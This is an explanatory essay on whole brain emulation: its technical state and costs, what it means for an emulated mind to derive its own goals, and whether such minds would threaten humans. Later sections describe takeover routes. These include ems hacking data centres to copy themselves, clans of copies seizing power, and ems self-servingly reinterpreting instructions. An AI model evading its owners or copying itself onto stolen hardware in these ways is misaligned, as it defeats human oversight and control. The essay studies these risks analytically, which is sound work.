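# Would emulated minds that derive their own goals threaten humans, and could emulations be limited to goals that people give them?

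## What a brain emulation is and how close the technology is

A brain emulation, or em, is hypothetical software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The technology is usually called whole brain emulation, or mind uploading. Nobody has made a human emulation, and even computer models of a fruit fly's brain are much simplified. People still debate ems because an em could do a person's job and its owner could copy it like any other file. Some writers argue that ems would be safe if they pursued only the goals that people gave them. Others reply that any mind capable enough to be useful could develop its own goals, and that some of those goals could conflict with human needs. The answer depends partly on what an em would retain from the original person.

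### The method

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with three stages. Researchers first record which neurons fire in a living brain, and when, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that detect engineered proteins that glow in active cells. Next they preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each cell from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

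In the last stage, programmers write a small mathematical model of each neuron and connect the models in a computer as the connectome prescribes. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a cell adds up the signals it receives, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The recordings from living brains help set the adjustable values, such as how strongly one cell excites the next. The model then gets a body, either a robot or a figure in a physics simulator, so that its sensory neurons can receive sights and touches and its motor neurons have something to move. If the emulation behaves differently from the original, the researchers collect better data.

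*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, divides the same work into two problems, scanning and functionalization. Scanning means reading out the state of a particular brain. Functionalization means finding the general rules by which neurons respond to inputs and change with experience. Scientists know the rules for responding, which operate over milliseconds, fairly well. They know much less about the rules for changing over hours and days. An emulation without those rules could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories.

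Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". They call a model that matches the outputs by other means a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably produce a made-up but plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

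That definition strongly suggests that an accurate emulation would want what the person wanted at the moment of the scan, and would go on setting itself goals in the way she did. An accountant's ambition, her attachment to her children and her habit of planning next year's work all depend on the connections between her neurons and on the chemistry that adjusts how they fire, and so does her skill with accounts. A scan does not sort the connections by purpose, and nobody yet knows how to sort them afterwards. Engineers who wanted the skill without the ambition would have to find out which connections produce each, and the main attraction of emulation is that they can copy everything without knowing this.

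A faithful emulation runs as scanned, with the original person's motives and character intact. A modified emulation is one whose motives, memories or abilities someone changed after the scan. Mistakes could also produce an unfaithful copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants, benzodiazepines and lost sleep affect how people learn or respond emotionally. It infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original in temperament and personality, rather like someone on a drug for years. An argument about danger can mostly leave open whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, because the danger depends on what the emulation would do.

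### What software adds to a mind

An operator could copy an em like any large file, turning one trained lawyer into a thousand who share every memory up to the moment of copying. She could pause it, and the em would notice only that the clock had jumped. She could save its state on Monday and restore it on Friday, erasing whatever the em had learned or decided in between. She could also change its speed. Biological neurons fire at most around 200 times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second, so an em with enough hardware could in principle do a day's thinking in minutes.

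The economist Robin Hanson worked out how such workers would change society in *The Age of Em* (2016), and much of the later dispute starts from his scenario. He supposes that sometime in the next century or so, engineers learn to scan and run human brains before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and he applies ordinary economics and social science to the result. A typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and most are "spurs", short-lived copies that do a single task. Competition among cheap copies pushes wages down to near subsistence. The economy might double every month, and the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems. Biological humans, far outnumbered by ems, retire and live on their investments in the em economy. Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected that the ems would be copies of the most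 docile, "robot-like" people, which Hanson disputed.

The em wages Hanson predicts depend on cheap hardware, and today's is far too expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a single em would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times real time. Even the low figure is a thousand times what a worker on $20 an hour earns. The paper presents these estimates as rough, and they were made with heavy use of the AI model Claude, so they are good for orders of magnitude at best. Still, the gap is three orders of magnitude, and running ems at the thousandfold speed Hanson describes would widen it.

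### Wiring diagrams

The largest complete connectomes are of fruit flies. In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct and is the largest whole-brain connectome to date, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Three months earlier, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) had published the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, with about 160,000 neurons, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. That map took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years. It is complete in the sense that it includes nearly all the neurons its tissue should contain, but the team had identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the detected synapses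 (the junctions between neurons).

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in late 2025 the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample at the same resolution was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system.

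Costs are falling, though. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in the 1980s and about $100 for recent work on small animals. Google Research has since released a tracing tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can label proteins that electron microscopes miss.

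Recording neural activity is the harder half of the problem because it needs a living animal. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its 302 neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can follow about a million cells at once, roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. To emulate a mammal, researchers will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

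### Simulated animals

The best-known whole-brain model of an animal is a fruit fly that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little it contains. The connectome becomes a matrix *A*, in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, positive if *j* excites its neighbours and negative if it inhibits them. The strength of each connection in the model is then

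*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *g* × *A*<sub>ij</sub>

where *g* is a single constant for the entire brain, which the team found by trial and error. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same timing. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and reached the neurons that start feeding, in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced a piece of grooming. But as Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model did no flying, socializing or learning.

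In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is senior scientist, announced that it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In the company's video, described in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), only a few neurons carry the brain's output to the body: two steer, one sets forward speed and one extends the mouthparts. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* adds that the scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and relied on movement patterns from the body model. Much of the lifelike walking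 therefore probably does not come from the fly's brain. The virtual fly also cannot form long-term memories, because its connections never change. When The Decoder reported the claim, Eon had not released the new part of the work, which is the link between brain and body.

The male fly connectome prompted a wave of amateur demonstrations in September 2026, with virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault, a neuroscientist, reviewed those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one game-playing demo had admitted that it was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw. A connectome records the number of synapses between two cells, but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of each neuron. Mineault still considers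 a working loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

For a dispute about goals, what these models omit matters more than how many neurons they have. An animal's wants change with experience, which requires changes in the connections between its neurons. Wants also depend on neuromodulators, chemical signals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave these out. A fly model that starts to feed when its sugar neurons are stimulated shows that wiring can produce a reflex. That is weak evidence about whether a copied brain would keep its owner's ambitions, although the argument from shared tissue does not depend on the fly result.

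Computers can already run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing. The team had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. With such approximate wiring and so few synapses, the model could not preserve anyone's memories or character.

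### What a human emulation would need

Schons thinks that a validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could arrive in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, since the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. A human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the same estimate for electron microscopes. It suggests that a well-designed expansion-microscopy operation, with some 16,000 microscopes running for a year, could cut this to about $4 billion, though no such operation exists.

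Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. People debating emulations nearly always imagine a copy of a particular person. A generic emulation would presumably have some kind of human drives, but its makers could not cite the life of a scanned person as evidence of its character.

Another objection to Hanson's scenario is that partial emulations and brain-inspired AI might arrive before emulations of whole people. Before anyone can run a whole person, engineers have to learn the general rules by which neurons compute and learn. They could then build AI on the same principles, or run copies of useful parts of a brain, without waiting for a complete scan of anyone's brain. Such systems might have much of a human's ability without the full set of human motives. The objection is plausible, but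 it depends on the parts being useful on their own, which nobody has tested at human scale.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and predicts that AI not based on brain scans will arrive first. It estimates that human-level AI will probably come within five to ten years, and that even with its help a human emulation would take roughly another year at least, because tissue has to be prepared and lab-grown neurons need months to mature. On that timetable, the first emulations would enter an economy that already had cheaper AI workers.

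## What it means for a mind to derive its own goals

A faithful emulation of a person would start its first job with the wants that person had developed over a lifetime, and its owner's instructions would be added to them. So a rule that emulations should pursue only assigned goals could mean several things, and some versions would cost the owner far more than others.

Suppose a company runs an em bookkeeper and tells it to close the accounts by Friday. This is an assigned goal, because someone else gave it to the em. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it wants because it serves another goal. An assigned goal can be either, since "assigned" describes only where the goal came from. If the em closes the accounts only so that the company will keep running it, the goal is instrumental. If it wants the accounts closed for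 no further reason, the goal is final.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume offered a way to tell final and instrumental goals apart. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he observed that people who will an action only as a means become indifferent to it once they learn that it won't produce the effect they wanted. In one of his examples, a merchant wants to know the total of his accounts with someone only so that he can learn what sum will pay his debt or serve him at market. If the creditor forgave the debt and the merchant had nothing to buy, he should lose interest in the total. The test can mislead, though, because someone may want a thing for several purposes and still want it after one of them no longer applies.

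### Four meanings

A self-derived goal is one that a mind arrives at by its own reasoning, drives or experience. The phrase "deriving its own goals" can refer to any of four activities:

- (a) planning: working out subgoals for an assigned goal
- (b) interpreting: deciding what a vague assignment means
- (c) acquiring: gaining new final goals through drives, learning or reflection
- (d) judging: weighing an assigned goal, then accepting or refusing it

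Judging may not produce a new desire, but it belongs on the list because a mind that can turn down an assignment has some say over which goals it pursues.

### Planning and interpreting

The simplest model of planning is a mind with a fixed goal function *U*, which gives every possible outcome *s* a score. For each action *a* open to it, the planner multiplies the score of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the results:

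*EU*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

The em then takes the action with the highest total. Let *U* be 1 if the accounts are correct and closed by Friday, and 0 otherwise. The em finds that a bank statement is missing. It reckons it has a 60% chance of success if it estimates the missing figures and a 90% chance if it asks the bank for a copy. So it asks the bank, and getting a reply becomes one of its goals.

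The em derived that goal from *U* and its beliefs about how accounts work. Nobody assigned it, and *U* does not mention banks. If the statement turns up in a shared folder on Wednesday, the probabilities change and the em stops caring whether the bank replies, as Hume's test predicts for an instrumental goal. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals in this way, although it usually has reason to keep its final goals. He also argues that some subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would serve almost any final goal, a thesis he calls instrumental convergence.

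Watson (1982), in his anthology *Free Will*, uses the same kind of calculation to separate two views of reason. On the view he associates with Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions", reason works out probabilities and expected values but does not set the initial scores. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also determines what is worth wanting, and can move a person to act by itself. If Hume is right, no amount of skill at planning could give the bookkeeper a new final goal unless some desire or drive also played a part, whereas on Plato's view hard thinking about what the accounts are for might be enough. Hume's view lends support to the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but Bostrom points out that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong.

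The example so far has given the em a precise goal, which a manager rarely does. "Close the accounts" might mean figures fit for a tax return, or figures good enough for a board meeting. A £300 discrepancy might deserve two days of tracing, or the manager might prefer to write it off. One way to model interpretation is to let *U*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> and so on stand for the things the manager could have meant. The em weights each by how likely it is, given the instruction and what the em knows about her:

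score(*a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*U*<sub>*i*</sub> | instruction) × *EU*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*)

The em can ask the manager what she meant, which is worth the interruption when the likely meanings call for different work and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The em is trying to do what she meant the whole time, but it may revise its guess several times during the week, and someone watching might think that its goals were changing.

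Interpreting instructions leaves room for abuse. An em that finds discrepancies tedious could persuade itself that the manager would not mind a write-off, much as human employees do. Its work would then partly serve its own wish to avoid tedium, even though it could describe everything it did as following instructions.

### Acquiring new final goals

In a mind of kind (c), *U* itself changes:

*U*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*U*<sub>*t*</sub>, *e*<sub>*t*</sub>)

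Here *U*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the mind wants for its own sake at time *t*, *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is its experience at that time, and *f* is the rule that turns old wants and new experience into later wants. In a human, *f* would have to cover boredom, habit, affection and much else, and nobody has written it down. A faithful emulation would still have *f* if its makers got the rules for learning right.

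Value drift is gradual change in what a mind wants. After closing the books for a year, the bookkeeper might want the ledgers tidy even when nobody will read them. It might also grow fond of the em that runs payroll and want the company to keep that em running. Neither desire helps close the accounts by Friday, so a planner that scored outcomes only by Monday's *U* would have no reason to adopt either.

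People can also set out to change what they want. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to love the child for its own sake, although she does not particularly like children now. Someone else might have a final goal of becoming a person who acts out of compassion. Both use their present goals to choose their future ones. Bostrom adds that people often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what they value. This makes some cases hard to classify. If an em stops caring about accuracy, its goals may have changed, or it may have discovered that it only ever wanted praise.

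In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene argues that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms in light of new information, and that humans have already begun to. Emulation would make this easier by giving access to every operation underlying a mind's functions, which would allow experiments with its reward functions. An em with that access to itself could rewrite *f* as well as *U*. Koene also warns that most modifications to human intelligence could endanger its survival, and that a mind without a fixed purpose grounded in its drives might become passive or kill itself. His argument rests mainly on natural selection and competition between minds, so it is weak evidence about what an actual em would do.

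Any change in *U* can be redescribed mathematically as the result of a larger, fixed function that scores each stretch of the em's life by whatever *f* would have made it want. But an owner could not predict what would score highest next month without knowing *f* and the em's experiences, so calling the goal fixed would not reassure the owner. A simpler way to argue that *U* never changes is to say that the bookkeeper might always have wanted satisfaction and just learned that tidy ledgers provide it. That claim is partly testable. If the em still wanted tidy ledgers after they had stopped giving it any satisfaction, then satisfaction was probably not the underlying goal.

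### Judging an assignment

Suppose an emulated bookkeeper discovers that the director wants next quarter's sales counted in this quarter. Closing the accounts as instructed would deceive the company's lenders. The bookkeeper could comply, refuse, or comply and report the director.

To choose between these, it needs some standard besides the assignment. Let *V* stand for everything else the em cares about. It accepts the assignment if it expects *V* to come out at least as well as it would after a refusal:

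*E*[*V* | accept] ≥ *E*[*V* | refuse]

A planner that had only *U* could not make this comparison, because leaving the accounts open scores zero on *U* whatever the reason. But *V* need not be new, since an em copied from an honest accountant could refuse because of the honesty it inherited. A mind can therefore judge its assignments without acquiring another final goal.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a more reflective kind of judgement in a 1971 essay that Watson reprints. Frankfurt calls people's desires about their own desires second-order desires. He imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand them, but has no wish to take it. Another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls this second kind of desire a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions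 is what makes someone a person. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". In his view, all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires are wantons.

A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether it should have those desires. A rational wanton is less safe than it sounds, even though it sounds close to the worker that people want when they ask for ems without goals of their own. It can still drop an assignment when another desire is stronger, as a dog drops a stick to chase a squirrel, and it can pick up new desires through conditioning. Taking away an em's ability to reflect on its desires would therefore prevent only some of its acquiring and judging of goals.

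### Hard cases

A soldier ordered to hold a bridge until dawn plans where to put the machine gun and interprets whether "hold" lets him fall back fifty metres. It is less clear whether he also judges the order itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) argues that anyone who acts must treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's command. In that thin sense, every soldier who obeys has accepted his orders, and no agent could lack (d) completely. An owner worried about control needs to know whether an emulation would refuse some orders, as a soldier might refuse to shoot prisoners. A record of obedience may not show this, because a soldier who is incapable of refusing looks just like one who has never received an order he objects to.

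A clerk who took her job for the salary can come to care about the work itself. If she would go on correcting errors in the ledgers without pay and with nobody to impress, accuracy has become one of her final goals. She acquired this goal herself, even though it is also what her employer wanted, so a self-derived goal does not have to conflict with an assigned one. She may never have decided to care about accuracy. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises the possibility that desires belong to us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, whether or not we freely adopted them.

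Persuasion can give someone a new subgoal or a new final goal. Suppose a colleague convinces an accountant that a client's fraud is hurting pensioners, and the accountant decides to expose it. If she already cared about pensioners, she has formed a new subgoal, but if the conversation made her care about them, she has acquired a new final goal with her colleague's help.

Drugs and brainwashing are harder to place, because philosophers disagree about what makes a motive someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into four groups:

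- On coherence accounts, such as Frankfurt's, a motive is the agent's own if it fits her higher-order attitudes, wherever those came from.
- Other philosophers require that her motives respond to a wide enough range of the reasons for and against what she does.
- A third group asks whether she can evaluate and adjust her motives by her own reasoning, an ability that indoctrination can destroy.
- Incompatibilists think that she does not govern herself at all if events outside her control determine her motives, so that mind control only makes a general problem vivid.

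Coherence accounts have trouble with manipulation. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a population conditioned to be content, might pass Frankfurt's test. Lecture notes from MIT give a similar objection, in which a hypnotist implants a second-order desire. One could require a third-order desire that endorses it, but the hypnotist could implant that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that the series stops when a person identifies decisively with a desire. This probably doesn't help, since a hypnotist could presumably implant the decisiveness as well.

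An owner can judge whether an em is dangerous without settling most of this dispute. Someone who drugs an accountant to make her want something has assigned her a goal, even if it feels like her own. If the craving is an accidental side effect of a drug, nobody assigned it, and it belongs with the goals that minds acquire through their drives. An intruder who edited an em's motives would also be assigning it a goal, so a mind that pursues only assigned goals is safe only if the right people assign them.

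The last case is an em whose original already wanted the work. For example, a company might scan an accountant who looked forward to closing the books every month, then tell the em to close the books. The goal would be both assigned and the em's own. Frankfurt's "willing addict" is similar. His addiction would make him take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he is also delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt adds that if another person had deliberately made him an addict, both of them might be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Nor would the em's motives be less its own because it inherited them. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody would have autonomy if it required people to create their desires from nothing. Autonomy instead requires the capacity to assess those desires critically.

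An em's own goals can match the ones it is assigned and later diverge from them. Bostrom warns that uploading or later enhancement could corrupt the motives an em inherits. Even a perfect copy could end up in conflict with its owner if its assignment changes. For example, if the company tells the em to shred the ledgers, the em will still be as attached to them as before.

### What a ban would remove

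A rule against self-derived goals could cover all four kinds or only some of them. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) requires (a) but wants to rule out (c), without contradiction. He defines intelligence to include planning, which he describes as the ability to create subgoals for an original goal. But he thinks people should not give an artificial general intelligence the ability to change its primary goal, because they would be building it to do tasks they set. He considers it a drawback of brain emulation that an em with the full freedom of a human mind could change its original goals and put itself first.

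Under a ban on (c) and (d), the bookkeeper could still do its work for the week, including getting the bank statement and working out what the manager meant by "close". But the company would lose a worker that might refuse to falsify the accounts, which honest owners could regret. Whether anyone could remove those capacities from a copied human brain and keep the rest is a separate question.

If the manager banned (a) and (b), she would have to list every step in advance, including what to do if the bank failed to answer, and word the list so exactly that the em never had to guess what she meant. She would then have done most of the thinking herself, and an ordinary accounting script could do the rest more cheaply. The ban would not even rule out new final goals, since very young children plan little and still come to want things. A ban on planning and interpreting would remove most of the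 ability that makes an em worth running, so it is a much stronger demand than a ban on acquiring final goals and judging assignments.

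## Whether emulations with goals of their own would threaten humans

A faithful emulation would form goals in all the ways people do. To endanger humanity, it would also need a motive for harming people or taking what they own, the means to do so, and an opportunity to act before anyone could stop it. Most people have wanted something that belonged to someone else, but hardly anyone has had the power to take everything. An emulation would start with human motives and could soon become more powerful than any human.

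### Inherited motives

The usual argument for trusting emulations compares them with AI that engineers build from scratch. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, a designed mind could be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so its designers have to put them there. An emulation would already have affection, guilt and a sense of fairness. For this reason, Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She points out that values differ starkly even among animals, and that the range of possible values is much wider.

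People also have long experience of predicting other people. A manager who knew the original accountant could often tell when the em was bored, offended or hiding a mistake. Auditors and police officers likewise rely on knowing what people do out of greed or fear. Salamon argues that people could therefore build many of the safeguards before the technology arrives.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum essay, accepts much of this argument although it opposes the research. It describes a true emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned", so its goals would roughly fit human ones, and judges the risk probably worth taking given the danger from other AI. But it warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in neuroscience. Engineers would train the missing parts to work well, which is easier than making them work as the human parts did. The result might behave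 just like the person for thirty seconds and then slowly become something alien. The argument from inherited values would not apply to such a mind.

Even a perfect copy of a human mind would inherit human faults. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans wage war, favour their own group and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. They suggest copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, which would be a different project from emulating a person.

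*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that ems would deserve more trust than AI, because researchers can see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a brain and will have put much more effort into designing and testing the model. This is a good reason not to assume that ems would be safer. It is less persuasive as a comparison of motives, because inspecting a mind makes it safer only if the inspectors can recognise a dangerous goal and correct it.

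### Choosing whom to scan

If an em inherits the character of the person it copies, its makers can try to choose someone of good character. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process modelled partly on how NASA picked its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers aged between 21 and 65, from all over the world, with no serious brain injury and no conviction for violence. The process would exclude people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. It would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

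Applicants would first fill in long questionnaires, made tedious on purpose to discourage the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with the researchers and each other for as long as the project could afford, so that the team could see how they behaved in daily life. Feygin and colleagues want people who are compassionate, averse to conflict and good at dealing with others. Using a standard psychological list of ten basic values, they would look for people who show "universalism" (care for all people and for nature) and "benevolence" (care for those close to oneself) and who are little motivated by power.

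Feygin and colleagues also want the first em to be happy, which may work against the rest of their plan. They would favour candidates high in achievement, stimulation and self-direction, because studies link these to life satisfaction. But the list defines self-direction as independent thought and action. A person like that would probably be good company and good at research, and would also be unusually likely to form goals of her own.

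The selection would test people only under human conditions. Months of shared living might reveal a bad temper or a habit of lying, but not what someone would do with a thousand copies of herself, since no candidate has ever had them. Feygin and colleagues do not rely on selection alone. They think an em would inevitably become superintelligent and, because it would not die, would probably turn malicious at some point. They would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, so that if one went rogue, the others could deal with it. This could work as a check if the team members ran on separate hardware at roughly equal speeds. If one got a large lead, the others would be in much the same position as biological humans.

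Carefully choosing the first person to emulate would also have little effect on who is emulated later. Once the technology worked, other companies and governments would choose people for their own reasons, and they might not prioritize compassion.

### Power, surroundings and grievances

Some human decency probably depends on rough equality of power. A shopkeeper who cheats her customers loses them, and a neighbour who steals tools may find that nobody will help him when his roof leaks. People also restrain themselves out of sympathy and principle, but in everyday life these motives usually operate alongside fear of the consequences. If an emulation could outthink everyone who might punish it, only its sympathy and principles could restrain it.

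Parents care for babies who can't retaliate, and many people look after relatives with dementia for years, so people can be kind to those weaker than themselves. But this kindness is selective. The same household may spend a lot of money treating a sick dog and still eat pork. An emulation could likewise remain devoted to the children of the person it was copied from but become indifferent to most other humans.

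Running faster than humans would make an em more likely to become indifferent to them. At a thousand times human speed, an em whose human sister took a minute to answer a question would experience a wait of nearly 17 hours. If she went away for the weekend, it would not hear from her for more than five years of its own time. Nearly all its friends, rivals and colleagues would have to be other ems. Even if the em formed new wants from experience exactly as the original brain did, it might develop a different character, because no human has ever had such experiences. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point with identical twins, whose lives can go very differently. They add that emulating an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not guarantee how the em would turn out.

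An em might also have good reason to resent its owners. In a 2016 review for Econlib, Bryan Caplan asked why owners would not drive ems to work with threats of pain and death. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that the best comparison for ems is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and worked hard in fear of execution. He thought terror might work even better on ems, because an owner with records of many similar workers would know accurately how much each could produce and could punish only those who fell short.

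A single weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy. But if Caplan is right about the incentives, owners could turn emulations of decent people into enemies without changing their code. The emulations would not need a strange new final goal to want to escape torture, because every scanned human would already have that wish.

### Speed and numbers

One person with a grudge or a large ambition can usually do only limited damage, partly because she has one body and a few decades of working life. A thousand emulated copies of her, running at a thousand times human speed, would do a million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers that humanity would be unlikely to keep up with.

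Copies may also find it easier to act together. Salamon lists reduced coordination problems as one way digital minds could change the world quickly, and suggests that a single "upload clan" could take over through economic competition or hacking. Shulman calls a closely united group of copies a superorganism. But copies won't necessarily cooperate. Copies of someone who wants his country to be rich might work together, but if the original wants to be president, his copies would all compete for the same job.

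How fast an em could run matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that a machine mind might think up to a million times faster than a human, doing more than a millennium of mental work in a day, which would make it very hard to control. The first ems could manage only about five times human speed, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains why. A detailed brain model has to advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the processors have to exchange results before the next step begins. To run *N* times faster than life, they must finish each step in

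100/*N* microseconds

At five times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds on the hardware the memo assumes, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed, the step has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes.

There would also be few ems at first. By the memo's forecast, the world's AI hardware will equal about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2027. If each em needed 20,000 of them, all of that hardware could run 5,000 ems, and 1% of it could run 50. Even at top speed, all 5,000 together would do only as much thinking as 25,000 people. The hardware for one em could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. On these figures, the first ems could be dangerous as spies, hackers or advisers, but they would be too few to overwhelm humanity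 by numbers. Much cheaper hardware, or a simpler model of the brain that still preserved the person, would remove that protection.

Salamon thinks the speed of emulations could help make advanced AI safe. If one country got emulations four years before its rivals and ran them at a thousand times human speed, they could spend four thousand years of thinking on the problem. This plan works only if the emulations stay on the side of the people who made them. Salamon also thinks that other kinds of AI would soon follow, because emulated researchers could design them faster than human researchers can. Emulations with harmless goals could therefore still create a dangerous mind by mistake.

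### Who controls the hardware

An emulation needs a computer to run any copy it makes of itself, so Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger to computer security. They think emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their rights over processor time, but expect emulations to be more destabilizing for human geopolitics if attackers can easily steal that time.

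For example, if hardware is secure, a single ambitious em has to buy or rent space for every copy of itself. It therefore needs willing sellers and a source of income, and people can notice what it is doing. Without that security, the em can break into a data centre, copy itself there and use the copies to break into the next one. A human government could do the same with ems that it had stolen or trained as hackers. Somebody would probably notice the theft of computing power if each em needed 20,000 processors, but perhaps not if an em ever fitted on an office server.

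*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction project's forum, highlights one of the paper's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins". It adds that if capable non-human AI arrived before ems, it could probably hack or enslave an em easily. On the 2026 memo's timetable, AI would come first, so ems might be victims of an attack as well as attackers.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that safety depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Ems would probably be safer if they came sooner, while processors were slower, because they would then change the world more gradually. If scanning or neuroscience came last, hardware would already be cheap when the first em succeeded. Salamon describes the same situation for digital minds in general, where the number of copies quickly reaches the billions. Forecasters currently expect the main obstacles to be scanning and working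 out the rules of neural change, while computing keeps getting cheaper, which suggests the less safe order.

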